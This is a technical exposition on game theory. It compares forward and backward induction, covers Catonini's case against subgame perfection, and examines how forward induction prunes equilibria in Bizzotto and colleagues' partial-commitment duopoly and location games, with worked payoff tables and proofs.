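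Hillas and Kohlberg then add one redundant plan for each player. Player 1's new plan ends the game at once with probability 0.9, and player 2's ends it with (0, 0) at his first chance with probability 0.86. The rest of each plan randomises over choices the player already had. In one tree with these plans, the last stage has a single equilibrium, which gives 0.02 to player 1 and −0.14 to player 2. Player 1 would therefore continue where he was supposed to stop, and player 2 would then end the game, so both would still get 0. Hillas and Kohlberg conclude that a solution of the game must contain much more than its only subgame perfect equilibrium.

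Invariance reconciles forward and backward induction by keeping the recommendations of both. That may be right for a theorist who wants to know which expectations are self-enforcing, but it does not tell player 2 what to choose after seeing player 1 continue.

Govindan and Wilson's definition of forward induction, which restricts what players believe about the strategies behind an unexpected move, doesn't help him either. Suppose player 1 would get slightly less than $v$ if he stopped, so that there is no tie. He never has a good reason to play Left, so in any equilibrium where she stops, none of her plans to continue is a best reply. The definition therefore doesn't restrict what he believes after she continues, and both of his plans are consistent with it.

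### The same outcome with different plans

In every case in the earlier table, player 1 stops at once, so someone watching the game couldn't tell which principle the players followed. The two principles provably lead to the same observed play in all games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move, provided no player is indifferent between endings she may have to choose between.

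A small change puts Myerson's example into that class. As before, player 1 gets slightly less than $v$ if player 2 stops, but the simultaneous stage is now sequential. If both continue, player 1 can choose Bottom, which ends the game with (1, 8), or Top, after which player 2 chooses between Left for (9, 0) and Right for (0, 1). Under backward induction, player 2 continues at his first move because player 1 would then choose Bottom. Under strong rationalizability, he stops because a rational player 1 would have continued only in the hope of getting 9. But player 1 stops at once under both concepts because she expects a rational player 2 to choose Right after Top.

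Philip Reny showed in 1992 that forward and backward induction can prescribe different strategies in such games, as Catonini recounts in *Self-enforcing agreements and forward induction reasoning* (2017). Pierpaolo Battigalli proved in 1997 that strong rationalizability and backward induction nevertheless yield the same unique outcome. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) gives another example in which the plans differ. Player 2 continues at her first move under a forward-induction procedure but leaves under one based on backward induction.

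Jing Chen and Silvio Micali later gave a more general explanation. They showed that when players' strategies are deleted for being strictly dominated at some point the strategy allows play to reach, different orders of deletion can leave very different plans but lead to the same endings. Backward induction and strong rationalizability correspond to different orders. When weakly dominated strategies are deleted, the order can change the endings, which is why the forward order in Myerson's tied example could leave an equilibrium in which player 1 continues.

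Battigalli's theorem removes much of the conflict between forward and backward induction in predicting what people do in games of perfect information. It doesn't help a player who has been surprised, because the predicted outcome has already failed to occur and what happens next depends on the plans about which the two principles disagree.

### Catonini's case against subgame perfection

Catonini studies whether players would keep to a non-binding agreement made before the game. If a player deviates, the others try to explain the deviation as a rational choice. If deviating would be irrational for someone who believed in the agreement, they still assume the deviator is rational and conclude that the deviator didn't believe in the agreement. This can make a threat credible even when the threat is not part of any equilibrium of the subgame.

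In one of Catonini's examples, Ann and Bob each choose between two actions at the same time. They get 6 each if Ann chooses N and Bob chooses W, 2 each if they choose S and E, and nothing if they choose S and W. If they choose N and E, they go on to this subgame, with Ann's payoff first:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 9, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 3 |
| M | 0, 5 | 9, 0 | 0, 3 |
| D | 0, 7 | 0, 7 | 1, 8 |

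The subgame's only equilibrium is D and R, with payoffs (1, 8). Bob would therefore choose E, hoping for 8, and Ann would choose S to get 2 instead of 1. The only subgame perfect equilibrium gives each of them 2.

Suppose they agree on N and W, and Ann says that she will play U if Bob breaks the agreement. Against U he can get at most 5, so if he believes her he keeps to W and gets 6. Subgame perfection rejects the threat because U is not Ann's best reply to R. But if Bob has deviated, he must have doubted the threat, and Ann has to work out what he expected instead. If he gave D a probability of 0.6 and M a probability of 0.4, his expected payoff from L would be 6.2, compared with 6 from either W or R. A rational Bob may therefore be about to play L, and U is Ann's best reply to L.

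Ann doesn't need to be sure of this for the threat to be rational. If she thinks he will play either L or R, U is at least as good for her as D if she gives L a probability of at least 1/10, because U could give her 9 and D only 1. But she can't infer L from his deviation. He may have expected D and be about to play R, in which case carrying out the threat gives her 0 instead of 1. Catonini's argument shows that a rational Ann could carry out the threat, not that she must, and this is enough for Bob to reasonably believe her.

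An application to two competing firms works the same way. Each firm would earn 1,568 over two periods by using an old technology and charging 84 throughout. A firm that instead adopts a new technology in the first period and charges 56 earns 1,008 in that period. In the only equilibrium of the second period, the loyal firm charges 76, and the defector randomises between 52 and 80 and earns 576. The defector's total of 1,584 exceeds 1,568, so subgame perfection excludes the high-price agreement.

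But if the loyal firm charges 68 after a defection, the defector's total is at most 1,408. The threat is believable because a defector who expected 76 might well charge 52, and the best reply to 52 is 68. The loyal firm doesn't have to suppose that the defector foresaw this response, and a defector who had foreseen it would not have defected.

Catonini shows that, with two players, some agreement can secure an outcome if and only if the outcome comes from a Nash equilibrium that meets two conditions. Its strategies must survive strong rationalizability, and every best reply to the other player's strategy must lead to the same outcome. The equilibrium need not be subgame perfect. Games with more than two players have further requirements, because two players' threats against a third may be incompatible.

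These conclusions hold in the examples even if players make different assumptions about a deviator, for instance that the deviator expected everyone else to follow the agreed path and doubted only what would happen after a deviation. In Ann and Bob's game, suppose they agree on S and E, which gives each 2, and Ann chooses N instead. D can give her at most 1, so Bob should expect U or M, as player 2 expects Top in Myerson's example. He then has no reason to choose R merely because R and D are best replies to each other. He might still choose R if he thinks U and M are equally likely, since it gives him 3 and the other two actions give 2.5 on average. Even the subgame perfect outcome is therefore insecure unless Ann declares beforehand that she would play D.

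Catonini calls the insistence on subgame perfection in this literature "particularly misplaced". This argument is strong when players learn from a deviation that someone didn't share their expectations. It is weaker when only a slip could explain the deviation, or when everyone knows from long experience what happens in the subgame. Bob would then have little reason to expect M, and Ann little reason to expect L.

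The reliability of the prediction also depends on why the subgame has only one equilibrium. In Myerson's example, Right is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does. If both continue, player 1 needs only to believe that player 2 is rational to choose Bottom, so the prediction for that final stage is secure even after two surprising moves. In Ann and Bob's subgame, every action is a best reply to some action of the other player, so rationality alone rules out none of them. D and R is a reliable prediction there only if Ann and Bob already expect each other to play it.

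## What forward induction removes when a leader can commit only in part

In the outside-option game, player 1 gives up a payoff that the rules guarantee. A leader who commits to one set of actions instead of another gives up only the payoff she expected in a different subgame. The follower can draw different conclusions from her choice depending on which sets were available. Bizzotto and colleagues' model covers every possible collection of available sets. Some of its equilibria are so bad for the leader that one would like a reason to discard them.

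### The model and the leader's guarantee

A commitment structure lists the sets of actions the leader may commit to, which together must cover her whole range of possible actions. She publicly picks one set, and then she and the follower act simultaneously, with her action confined to that set. This is the Stackelberg model if every set contains a single action, and the Cournot model if the only set is the whole range. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the example of a fishing company. The number of boats it sends out limits its catch. Its competitors can count the boats, but they don't know how much it has decided to catch.

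Write $R(x)$ for the follower's best reply to the leader's action $x$, and $U(x) = u(x, R(x))$ for what the leader then gets. If she ends up at action $b$ after picking the set $S$, subgame perfection requires

$$u(x, R(b)) \le u(b, R(b)) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } S.$$

The leader picks the set whose continuation equilibrium gives her the highest $U$. The condition compares $b$ only with other actions in $S$, so $b$ can be an equilibrium when $S$ excludes the actions she would otherwise choose over it.

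The leader can never get more than her Stackelberg payoff. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that she gets at least her lowest Cournot payoff if the sets are intervals that don't overlap.

The proof is easiest to follow with finitely many intervals. Suppose the leader ends up at $x^*$ and, given the follower's reply, would like to go higher. Then $x^*$ must be the top of its interval, since otherwise she would go higher. In the next interval up, the continuation is either a Cournot action or again the top of the interval, with the leader wanting to go higher still. The second case can't hold in every interval above $x^*$, because she can't go higher than the top of the whole range. So some interval above $x^*$ has a Cournot continuation. She could have picked that interval, so her payoff at $x^*$ must be at least as high as it would be there. The same argument runs downwards if she would like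 to go lower. If she wants to go neither higher nor lower, $x^*$ is itself a Cournot action.

The guarantee may be worth little when there are several Cournot outcomes. If the duopoly's costs change so that the leader earns $x - xy - 0.4x^2$, the Cournot quantities are 0, 5/9 and 5/4, which earn her 0, about 0.12 and 0.625, and her guarantee is zero. With the original costs, she earns $x - xy - 0.6x^2$, the only Cournot quantity is 5/11, and any division into intervals guarantees her 15/121, about 0.124.

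### A leader held below her Cournot payoff

Now let the original duopoly have this commitment structure:

$$\left(\tfrac18, \tfrac13\right] \quad \text{and} \quad \left[0, \tfrac18\right] \cup \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac53\right].$$

The second set has a gap in the middle. In the 2022 version, Bizzotto and colleagues suggest how such a gap could arise. The leader can make up to 1/8 with her old equipment, between 1/8 and 1/3 by buying new equipment, or more than 1/3 by outsourcing production. Only buying the equipment commits her to one of these ranges. If she doesn't buy it, she can still use the old equipment or outsource.

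The follower's best reply to $x$ is $(1-x)/1.2$, so for quantities up to 1 the leader gets

$$U(x) = \frac{x}{6} + \frac{7x^2}{30}.$$

The two subgames have three equilibria between them:

| Set | Leader produces | Follower produces | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/8, 1/3] | 1/3 | 5/9 | 11/135, about 0.081 |
| [0, 1/8] with (1/3, 5/3] | 5/11 | 5/11 | 15/121, about 0.124 |
| [0, 1/8] with (1/3, 5/3] | 1/8 | 35/48 | 47/1920, about 0.024 |

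The last row exists because the leader's set has a gap between 1/8 and 1/3. Her best quantity against 35/48 is about 0.226, which belongs to the other set. Within her own set, 1/8 gives her 0.0245 and anything above 1/3 gives her less than 0.0237, so she stays at 1/8 by a small margin. If the gap ended at 0.32 instead, she would produce just above 0.32 and this equilibrium would disappear.

The whole game therefore has two subgame perfect equilibria. In one, the leader picks the second set and both firms produce 5/11. In the other, she expects outputs of 1/8 and 35/48 if she picks the second set, so she picks the first and settles for 1/3. In the story, she buys equipment that leaves her worse off than in the Cournot outcome because, if she didn't, the follower would take it as a sign that she meant to keep using the old machines and would flood the market.

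The example is one case of a more general result. Bizzotto and colleagues show that, in games with a single Cournot outcome and some regularity conditions, some structure can hold the leader below her Cournot payoff whenever the product of the slopes of the two best-reply functions at that outcome is more than 1/2. In the example, each slope is −5/6, so the product is 25/36, or about 0.69.

### What the second set reveals

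Suppose everyone expects the equilibrium at 1/3, but the leader picks the second set. She has turned down a payoff of 11/135, and only the Cournot equilibrium of the second subgame gives her more, as van Damme's criterion requires. But the follower doesn't have to assume that she expects an equilibrium. He can consider whether she might be planning to produce 1/8.

If he produces $y$, a leader who produces 1/8 earns

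$$\frac{1-y}{8} - \frac{0.6}{64}.$$

This is more than 11/135 only if his output $y$ is below about 0.273. But then she would rather produce more than 0.6, which the second set allows and which would earn her at least 0.22. For 1/8 to be her best quantity in the set, $y$ must be at least 0.725, and then she earns at most 0.025. So 1/8 is never both her best choice and a quantity that earns her at least the 11/135 she gave up. Quantities below 1/8 are even worse. Formally, picking the second set in order to produce 1/8 is never a weak best response to the outcome under test.

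A follower who believes that the leader is rational must therefore expect her to produce more than 1/3. His best reply to any such quantity is less than 5/9, the amount he would have produced if she had picked the first set and made 1/3. If she picks the second set, he produces less and she can produce more than 1/3, as she wanted. Even if he produced 5/9, she could produce 10/27 and earn about 0.082, slightly more than 11/135. So she picks the second set, and the equilibrium at 1/3 fails. If the players continue to reason about each other's best replies, both produce 5/11.

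The 11/135 payoff is not certain, because it depends on the follower producing 5/9 after the first set. But a rational follower who knows that the leader is producing more than 1/8 will produce at most 35/48. Against 35/48, the leader can still earn 0.031 in the first set, which is more than the 0.025 that 1/8 can earn when it is her best choice in the second. The follower can therefore rule out 1/8 even if he thinks she was very pessimistic about the first set.

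As in the outside-option game, the inference can fail when the follower doesn't know the leader's payoffs. If the leader may be unable to afford either the new equipment or outsourcing, and only she knows whether she can, a follower who sees the second set may be right to expect 1/8. Someone applying the argument to a real firm would want to find out whether its competitors know that it can outsource.

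Forward induction also removes the worst equilibrium that any commitment structure can produce in this duopoly. The structure lets the leader commit to either (0, 5/18] or a second set that contains 0 and everything above 5/18. In equilibrium, she produces 5/18 and earns about 0.064. If she picked the second set, the follower would expect her to produce nothing and would produce 5/6 himself. Any quantity above 5/18 would then lose her money, so producing nothing would be her best choice. Forward induction rules out the follower's expectation, because a leader who meant to produce nothing wouldn't have turned down 0.064 to do it. The argument is simpler than in the last case because producing nothing pays zero whatever the follower does.

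The inference also holds when the leader moves only once. Bizzotto and colleagues show that, when the sets don't overlap, their model can also be read as one in which the leader just produces a quantity and the follower learns which set it belongs to. The two versions have the same equilibrium outcomes if, in the second, the follower must believe that she chose her best quantity within the set he observes, given how he replies. They also have the same reduced strategic form, so anyone who accepts invariance has to treat them alike. If a mediator in the second version tells the follower only that the leader's quantity isn't strictly between 1/8 and 1/3, he can rule out 1/8 for the same reason as before.

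### Overlapping sets and an exact tie

Bizzotto and colleagues' other main example is about two firms with complementary production processes that choose where to put their plants on a line from 0 to 1. If the leader locates at $x$ and the follower at $y$, her payoff is

$$xy + (1-x)(1-y) - \tfrac12\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2 - \tfrac32\left(y-\tfrac12\right)^2,$$

and his has the same form with the letters swapped. Each firm's best reply is to locate on the same side of the centre as the other and twice as far out, or at the end of the line if that would be too far. The Cournot locations are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1, and each pays the leader 1/2.

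The leader can commit to $[0, x^*]$ or to $[1-x^*, 1]$, where $x^*$ is between 1/2 and 1, so she rules out one end of the line or the other. The two intervals overlap, so the guarantee for interval partitions doesn't apply. Take $x^* = 3/4$. If she picks [0, 3/4] and the follower expects her at 3/4, he goes to 1. She would like to follow him there but can't, so she stays at 3/4 and gets 11/32, or about 0.34. If she picks [1/4, 1], there is a mirror-image equilibrium in which she locates at 1/4, he goes to 0, and she again gets 11/32. Because she gets the same payoff from either set, there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which she picks [0, 3/4] and gets 11/32, although either set would have let the two firms meet at the centre.

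Suppose the players expect this equilibrium and she picks [1/4, 1] instead. The subgame has three equilibria, at 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which pay her 11/32, 1/2 and 1/2. The first pays exactly what she gave up, so a test that discards only continuations in which she loses by deviating discards none of them. A follower can expect 1/4 without assuming that she made a mistake, because she would have lost nothing by deviating even if she expected 1/4 herself. Ruling out 1/4 would require the further assumption that she hoped for a strict gain.

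The problem also arises without a tie. If the first set is instead [0, 0.7] and the second is still [1/4, 1], there is an equilibrium in which she picks the first set, locates at 0.7 and gets 0.4. The bad continuation after [1/4, 1] still pays her 0.34, so she would now lose by switching to it. But the follower still can't rule out that she would switch in order to locate at 1/4. If she expected him at, say, 1/3, then 1/4 would be her best location in the second set and would pay her 0.51. In the duopoly, no belief about the follower justified 1/8 in this way. The difference is that a leader at 1/4 is as close as her set allows to a place she would like to reach, while a leader at 1/8 is there only because her set excludes the larger quantities she would prefer.

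If the follower also assumes that she took the equilibrium outcome seriously, his inference supports the bad continuation instead of excluding it. She is willing to pick [0, 0.7] only if he would answer [1/4, 1] by locating at about 0.06 or closer to 0. Against any such location, her best reply within [1/4, 1] is 1/4, and against 0.06 it pays her 0.4, the same as staying with [0, 0.7]. Locating at 1/4 is therefore the only plan behind her deviation that is relevant in Govindan and Wilson's sense. A follower who applies their definition must expect her at 1/4 and go to 0, which keeps her from deviating. Van Damme's criterion doesn't apply, since two equilibria of the subgame pay her more than 0.4. A theorist could still exclude the bad continuation by assuming that the firms always coordinate on some equilibrium and that she expected one that pays her more than 0.4. But this is the weaker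 kind of exclusion, because it relies on coordination as well as rationality.

Bizzotto and colleagues write that forward induction eliminates some, but not all, of the equilibria that leave the leader below her Cournot payoff. Their own example of one that survives comes from a location game in which the sets don't overlap and the off-path subgame has a single equilibrium. Others can survive when the sets overlap, even though the off-path subgame then has three equilibria.

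### Finite games and continuous ranges

Kohlberg and Mertens's results on stable sets, like Govindan and Wilson's theorems, are about finite games, while the leader here chooses from a continuous range. The difference matters because the leader has no best quantity in the second set when the follower's output in the duopoly is between 0.6 and 0.725. She wants to be as close to 1/3 as possible, but the set contains only quantities above 1/3, so there is always a closer one. Definitions that refer to best replies at every point need some modification before they apply to such a set.

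The simplest repair is to let the firms choose from a fine grid of quantities. The second subgame then has at least one more equilibrium, because the two already found have index 1 each and the indices must add up to 1. In the extra equilibrium, the leader randomises between 1/8 and the smallest quantity above 1/3 and earns about 0.025. This is also far below 11/135, so the argument against the equilibrium at 1/3 still holds. The tie in the location game holds only if the grid is symmetric between the two ends of the line, but this matters little because the bad continuation also survives without the tie.

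### When players can commit to whatever they like

The leader in the duopoly would not need forward induction if her commitment structure contained one more set. If she could decline to commit, by picking the whole range, the follower would expect her to produce 5/11 and she would get at least 0.124. If she could commit to producing exactly 1, she would get 0.4. She does badly in Bizzotto and colleagues' model because she can neither decline to commit nor commit to a single quantity. They make this comparison in general terms to distinguish their model from older work in which players choose their own restrictions.

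In the older work, both players usually commit. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, studies games with two stages, in which players first rule out some of their strategies and then play what remains. He finds that this can make efficient play possible in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, illustrates the idea with a small game:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
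| a | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| b | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without commitment, the game has one equilibrium, in which both players choose b and get 1. If player 1 first gives up b while player 2 gives up nothing, player 2's best reply is a, and both get 2. But there is also an equilibrium in which both players begin by giving up a and so end up at (b, b) again. Forward induction can't rule this out, because if player 1 gives up b instead, player 2 may understand what she is doing, but he has already given up a, the action she wants him to take.

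Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, let two players simultaneously restrict themselves to closed intervals of a continuous range of actions. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game remains possible, as does every outcome in which one player leads and the other follows. To find the remaining outcomes, it is enough to consider cases where one player commits to a single action and the other makes his best reply to it the upper or lower limit of his range. In a duopoly, for example, firm 1 can commit to producing 0.7 while firm 2 commits to producing at least 0.25. Firm 1 then earns 0.231. It would prefer to be the Stackelberg leader and produce 1, but with firm 2 committed to at least 0.25, producing 1 would earn only 0.15. Firm 2's commitment deters firm 1 even though it leaves firm 2 some freedom. Once both firms have chosen their intervals, the remaining duopoly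 has a single equilibrium, so the many possible outcomes come from the commitment stage, where neither firm has yet seen a move it could interpret.

Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, get a much sharper prediction from finite games by making three changes. Each restriction costs a little, players can go on restricting themselves for several rounds, and a player can also give up the right to make further commitments. One of their examples is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation pays best but is risky:

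| | Cooperate | Play safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 100, 100 | 20, 90 |
| Play safe | 90, 20 | 80, 80 |

Suppose neither player commits and both then play safe. Either of them could have committed to cooperating, and the other would have cooperated too, since 100 is more than 90. The player who committed would then have received 100 minus the small cost of committing, instead of 80. The players also cannot both commit to playing safe, because once one has done so, the other will play safe anyway and can save the cost of committing. The only outcome left is that both cooperate, which they can do without either committing.

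Dutta and Ishii compare this with burning money, where an unused option also settles the outcome. Their version requires only subgame perfection, not repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies, and it still works when both players have the option. I think this is because a commitment to cooperate, unlike burned money, needs no interpretation.

The other player only has to compare 100 with 90. The leader in the duopoly has no such action to commit to, because her second set still contains 1/8. She depends on the follower to work out that she won't choose it.

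Without the right to give up further commitments, players may rule out the best outcome. Dutta and Ishii construct a four-action game in which both players begin by doing so, because refusing would lead to a still worse equilibrium among the remaining actions. If one player could give up further commitments, the other would have to take the lead and would have every reason to steer towards the best outcome.

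The result covers games in which the players rank all outcomes alike, and a class of games with ranked equilibria that includes the stag hunt. It doesn't extend to finite games in general. Bade and colleagues found that extra rounds of commitment change nothing when players restrict themselves to intervals, but Ishii gives finite games in which extra rounds make new outcomes possible. In one of these games, an equilibrium requires players to randomise over their commitments if there is one round, but not if there are two.

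## Why the argument has no force when off-path subgames have one equilibrium

In the duopoly and in the location game with overlapping sets, the leader did badly because she expected a bad continuation after the set she turned down. Bizzotto and colleagues give another location game in which the bad continuation follows the set she picks. The equilibrium in that game gives her less than every Cournot payoff, but forward induction can't remove it.

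### A location game with a gap

The two firms and their payoffs are the same as before. The leader can now commit to either

$$\left[\tfrac19, \tfrac49\right) \quad\text{or}\quad \left[0, \tfrac19\right) \cup \left[\tfrac49, 1\right].$$

Bizzotto and colleagues print the second set without its upper endpoint, 1, but their sets must cover the whole line, so the second set should include 1.

The calculations are easier with distances from the centre. If the leader locates at $x$ and the follower at $y$, let $a = x - \tfrac12$ and $b = y - \tfrac12$. Her payoff becomes

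$$\tfrac12 + 2ab - \tfrac12 a^2 - \tfrac32 b^2.$$

For a given $b$, this payoff is highest at $a = 2b$, so each firm wants to be twice as far from the centre as the other. The payoff falls equally on both sides of that point, so if the leader's set doesn't contain her ideal location, she chooses the location in the set that is nearest to it.

The first set lies entirely to the left of the centre. Wherever in it the follower expects the leader to be, he goes further left, and she then wants to go further left still. She stops only at 1/9, the left end of the set. He goes to 0, and she gets 71/162. Neither firm would randomise, because each has a single best location against anything the other might do, so the first set has exactly one equilibrium.

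The second set has four:

| Set | Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/9 | 0 | 71/162, about 0.438 | 29/54, about 0.537 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second | 4/9 | 7/18 | 319/648, about 0.492 | 325/648, about 0.502 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The equilibria at 0, 1/2 and 1 are the Cournot outcomes. The one at 4/9 exists because of the gap. When the follower is at 7/18, the leader prefers 5/18, which is halfway between 1/9 and 4/9. Her set contains 4/9 but not 1/9, and every point below 1/9 is further from 5/18 than 4/9 is, so she stays at 4/9. If the gap began even slightly to the right of 1/9, she would choose a point below the gap instead, and this equilibrium would disappear.

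Since 319/648 is more than 71/162, there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which she picks the second set, locates at 4/9 and gets less than the 1/2 she would get in any Cournot outcome.

### Why neither choice tells the follower anything

Suppose everyone expects this equilibrium, but the leader picks the first set. The follower can ask what she hopes to gain. In the outside-option game, player 2 could explain entry, because another equilibrium of the subgame would have made it worthwhile. Here the only equilibrium of the subgame puts her at 1/9 and him at 0, and her payoff is lower than the one she gave up. He may conclude that she made a mistake, but he has no other equilibrium to switch to.

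The follower also can't learn which continuation she expects from her picking the second set, which everyone expected her to do. All four continuations give her more than the 71/162 she turned down, so she would have picked the second set whichever one she expected. He therefore can't rule out that she expects the one that gives her 4/9. Player 1's entry was uninformative for the same reason when her outside option was worth less than 15/8.

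### The general statement

The same reasoning covers any game in which one player makes a single public choice between subgames. Let $E_j$ be the set of equilibria of subgame $j$, and take a subgame perfect equilibrium in which player 1 chooses subgame $k$ and the players expect continuation $e_j$ in each subgame $j$. Write $u_1(e)$ for what player 1 gets in continuation $e$, and let

$$w = \max_{j \ne k} u_1(e_j)$$

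be the most she could have had by choosing differently. An equilibrium-based inference can do two things:

- After an unexpected choice $j$, it can replace $e_j$ with another member of $E_j$.
- After the expected choice $k$, it can discard members of $E_k$ that pay player 1 less than $w$.

If every unchosen subgame has only one equilibrium, the argument adds nothing to subgame perfection. The first step can't replace $e_j$, because $E_j$ has no other member, and the second can't discard $e_k$, because subgame perfection already requires $u_1(e_k) \ge w$.

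The proof also holds when unchosen subgames have several equilibria, as long as none of them gives player 1 a higher payoff than $u_1(e_k)$. Replacing $e_j$ with another equilibrium of the same subgame then never gives her a reason to deviate.

In the burning-money game, the argument first determined how play would continue if player 1 burned a unit, and this raised the payoff she gave up by not burning it. If each unchosen subgame has only one equilibrium, its value to her is fixed from the start, so the argument cannot raise it.

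The proof also shows why the second set in the location game contains all three Cournot locations. A Cournot location is the leader's best reply on the whole line, so it remains her best reply in any set that contains it. If the first set had contained one, the only equilibrium of the subgame that follows it would have had both firms locating there, and she would have chosen that set and got 1/2. An equilibrium of this kind can therefore give her less than her lowest Cournot payoff only if no unchosen set contains a Cournot action.

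In the 2022 version of their paper, Bizzotto and colleagues say that forward induction changes none of their main insights. The location game supports this for the leader's guarantee, because one surviving equilibrium is enough to show that forward induction doesn't restore the Cournot payoff as a lower bound. But the game doesn't show how common such equilibria are, and in the duopoly forward induction removed both of the low-payoff equilibria discussed earlier.

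### What if the deviator isn't playing an equilibrium?

The proof assumes that a player who has deviated once will go on to play an equilibrium of the subgame she has reached. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) questions this assumption because a deviation that others observe may be a sign of a further one they can't see. A player who unexpectedly enters a subgame may be hoping for a payoff that its equilibrium doesn't offer. The conflict between forward and backward induction showed that whether a unique equilibrium reliably predicts play after an unexpected move depends on the subgame, so the location game is worth checking without assuming equilibrium play after the deviation.

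A small game from Catonini shows how such a check works. Ann chooses N or S while Bob chooses W or E. They get 3 each from N and W, 2 each from S and E, and nothing from S and W. After N and E they play this subgame, with Ann's payoff first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| D | 0, 6 | 3, 5 |

In the subgame's only equilibrium, both players randomise evenly and Ann expects 1.5, so the only subgame perfect outcome of the whole game is S and E. Suppose they agree on that outcome without discussing what would follow a deviation, and Ann chooses N. She can beat the 2 she gave up only by playing D and hoping for R. So if Bob believes that she is rational and expected him to choose E, he expects D and plays L, which gives him 6 rather than 5. Once Ann foresees L, she can get at most 1 by deviating, so she keeps to S.

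Ann's deviation is justified at first but not later. Bob ends up planning to play L for certain. He would randomise in the subgame's equilibrium, but either plan deters her. This doesn't happen in every game with a unique off-path equilibrium. In Catonini's game where Ann and Bob each have three actions after N and E, Ann's deviation stays justifiable however long they reason.

### Strong rationalizability in the location game

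In the location game, suppose each firm initially believes that the other will follow the expected path, with the leader at 4/9 and the follower at 7/18. The leader then picks the first set only if she expects at least 319/648 from it. The table shows how strong rationalizability proceeds under this restriction on beliefs.

| Round | Where the leader might locate in the first set | Where the follower might locate in reply |
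|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere in the set | Below 7/18 |
| 2 | Below 5/18 | Below 7/18 |
| 3 | Below 5/18 | Below 1/18 |
| 4 | She no longer picks this set | Below 1/18 |

In the first round, the leader may expect the follower to be anywhere. If she expects him at 11/36, for example, her best location is 1/9, which gives her a payoff of about 0.519, so picking the first set makes sense. The follower knows that she is to the left of 4/9, so he locates below 7/18. In the second round she anticipates this, and her best location is below 5/18. She can still hope for as much as 0.525, which she would get at 1/9 if he were at about 0.24.

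In the third round, the follower works out that the leader is below 5/18, so he locates below 1/18. Against a follower that close to 0, the first set gives her a payoff below 307/648, or about 0.474, so from the fourth round on she has no good reason to pick it. If she picks it anyway, he adopts the best explanation that fits her choice. That explanation still puts her below 5/18, so he still locates below 1/18. The equilibrium at 4/9 survives even though he never becomes certain that she is at 1/9.

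This result depends on the belief in the path. Without it, the leader might pick the second set without knowing whether the follower will go to 0 or to 1. If she thinks the two equally likely, her best location is the centre, where she expects only 1/8. A leader with that worry can reasonably choose the first set in every round. The reasoning within that set, carried to its end, then puts her at 1/9 and him at 0.

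So assuming more about the players' initial beliefs leaves the follower's reply to the first set less definite. Battigalli and Catonini (2025), in *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward-Induction Reasoning*, trace such effects to strong belief. A player who holds on to a detailed theory for as long as the evidence allows may not do the same for a weaker theory that it implies, because once a move refutes the detailed theory, strong belief in it no longer restricts what the player thinks.

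In their example, a sender has three possible types and two messages. All three types send the first message whether or not the receiver is certain of the sender's type at the start, but that certainty changes the receiver's planned response to the second message. They prove that when restrictions concern only initial beliefs about private information, adding them never creates new paths of play, although it may change plans off the path. Belief in an agreed path is a different kind of restriction, so their theorem doesn't cover the location game.

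### How long a deviation can stay justified

Battigalli and Catonini (2022), in *Path agreements and off-path uncertainty*, vary the number of rounds by changing the players' attitude to risk. Ann and Bob agree on a path that pays Ann 9. She can deviate to a subgame in which she chooses among G, H, J and K while Bob chooses among C, D, E and F. G and H pay her 4 whatever he does. The other money payoffs depend on his action:

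| Bob's action | What J pays Ann | What K pays Ann | What Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| D | 16 | 0 | 5 against G or H, 1 against J or K |
| E | 0 | 0 | 16 against G or J, otherwise 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 16 against H or K, otherwise 0 |

Ann can gain from deviating only by playing J against D or K against C. If both players care only about expected money, Bob never chooses C or D, because tossing a coin between E and F gives him 8 on average whatever Ann does. Once Ann considers his incentives, she has no reason to deviate.

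Now let each player's utility be the square root of the money. The coin toss is worth less to Bob, and D becomes his best choice if he thinks G and H are equally likely. Ann can now justify deviating to play J. But if Bob sees her deviate, he expects J and plays E, so she gets nothing.

If we take the square root again, C also becomes a reasonable choice for some beliefs, and Ann can justify both J and K. D is never Bob's best choice against any mixture of J and K, which rules out J. Only K is left, and Bob replies to it with F, which rules out K as well.

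Ann keeps to the agreement in all three cases. If she didn't, Bob might play either E or F in the first case, but would play E in the second and F in the third. The subgame has several equilibria in the first case, but in all three cases every equilibrium gives Ann the same utility as a sure 4. The weaker condition in the general proof therefore holds, and an equilibrium-based inference couldn't upset the agreement either.

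Battigalli and Catonini prove that a credible path agreement stays credible when players become more averse to risk or to unknown odds. Their framework allows only finitely many actions at each stage. If we put the location game on a fine grid that includes the locations named above, the four rounds work in the same way, so greater risk aversion wouldn't break the equilibrium at 4/9.

### Deliberate deviations make things worse for the leader

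Definitions that start from an equilibrium outcome but don't require equilibrium play after a deviation lead to the same conclusion. In any weakly sequential equilibrium that Govindan and Wilson would consider here, the follower must respond to the first set by locating at 5/54 or closer to 0, because otherwise the leader would pick that set. Against 5/54, the leader gets exactly 319/648 by picking the first set and locating at 1/9. Every other plan for the first set gives her less than that against any reply that deters her. A follower who considers only the plans that Govindan and Wilson call relevant therefore expects 1/9 and goes to 0, as in the subgame's equilibrium.

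Kohlberg and Mertens's test with small mistakes shows why the argument works differently here than in the outside-option game. Suppose the leader's accidental choices of the first set usually put her just below 4/9. The follower would then locate near 7/18, and the leader would want to pick the first set on purpose, but locate far to the left. Once she makes about four deliberate choices of 1/9 for every five accidents, the follower's best reply is 5/54, and the leader no longer gains by making more deliberate choices. If the mistakes are small enough, she still picks the second set almost always.

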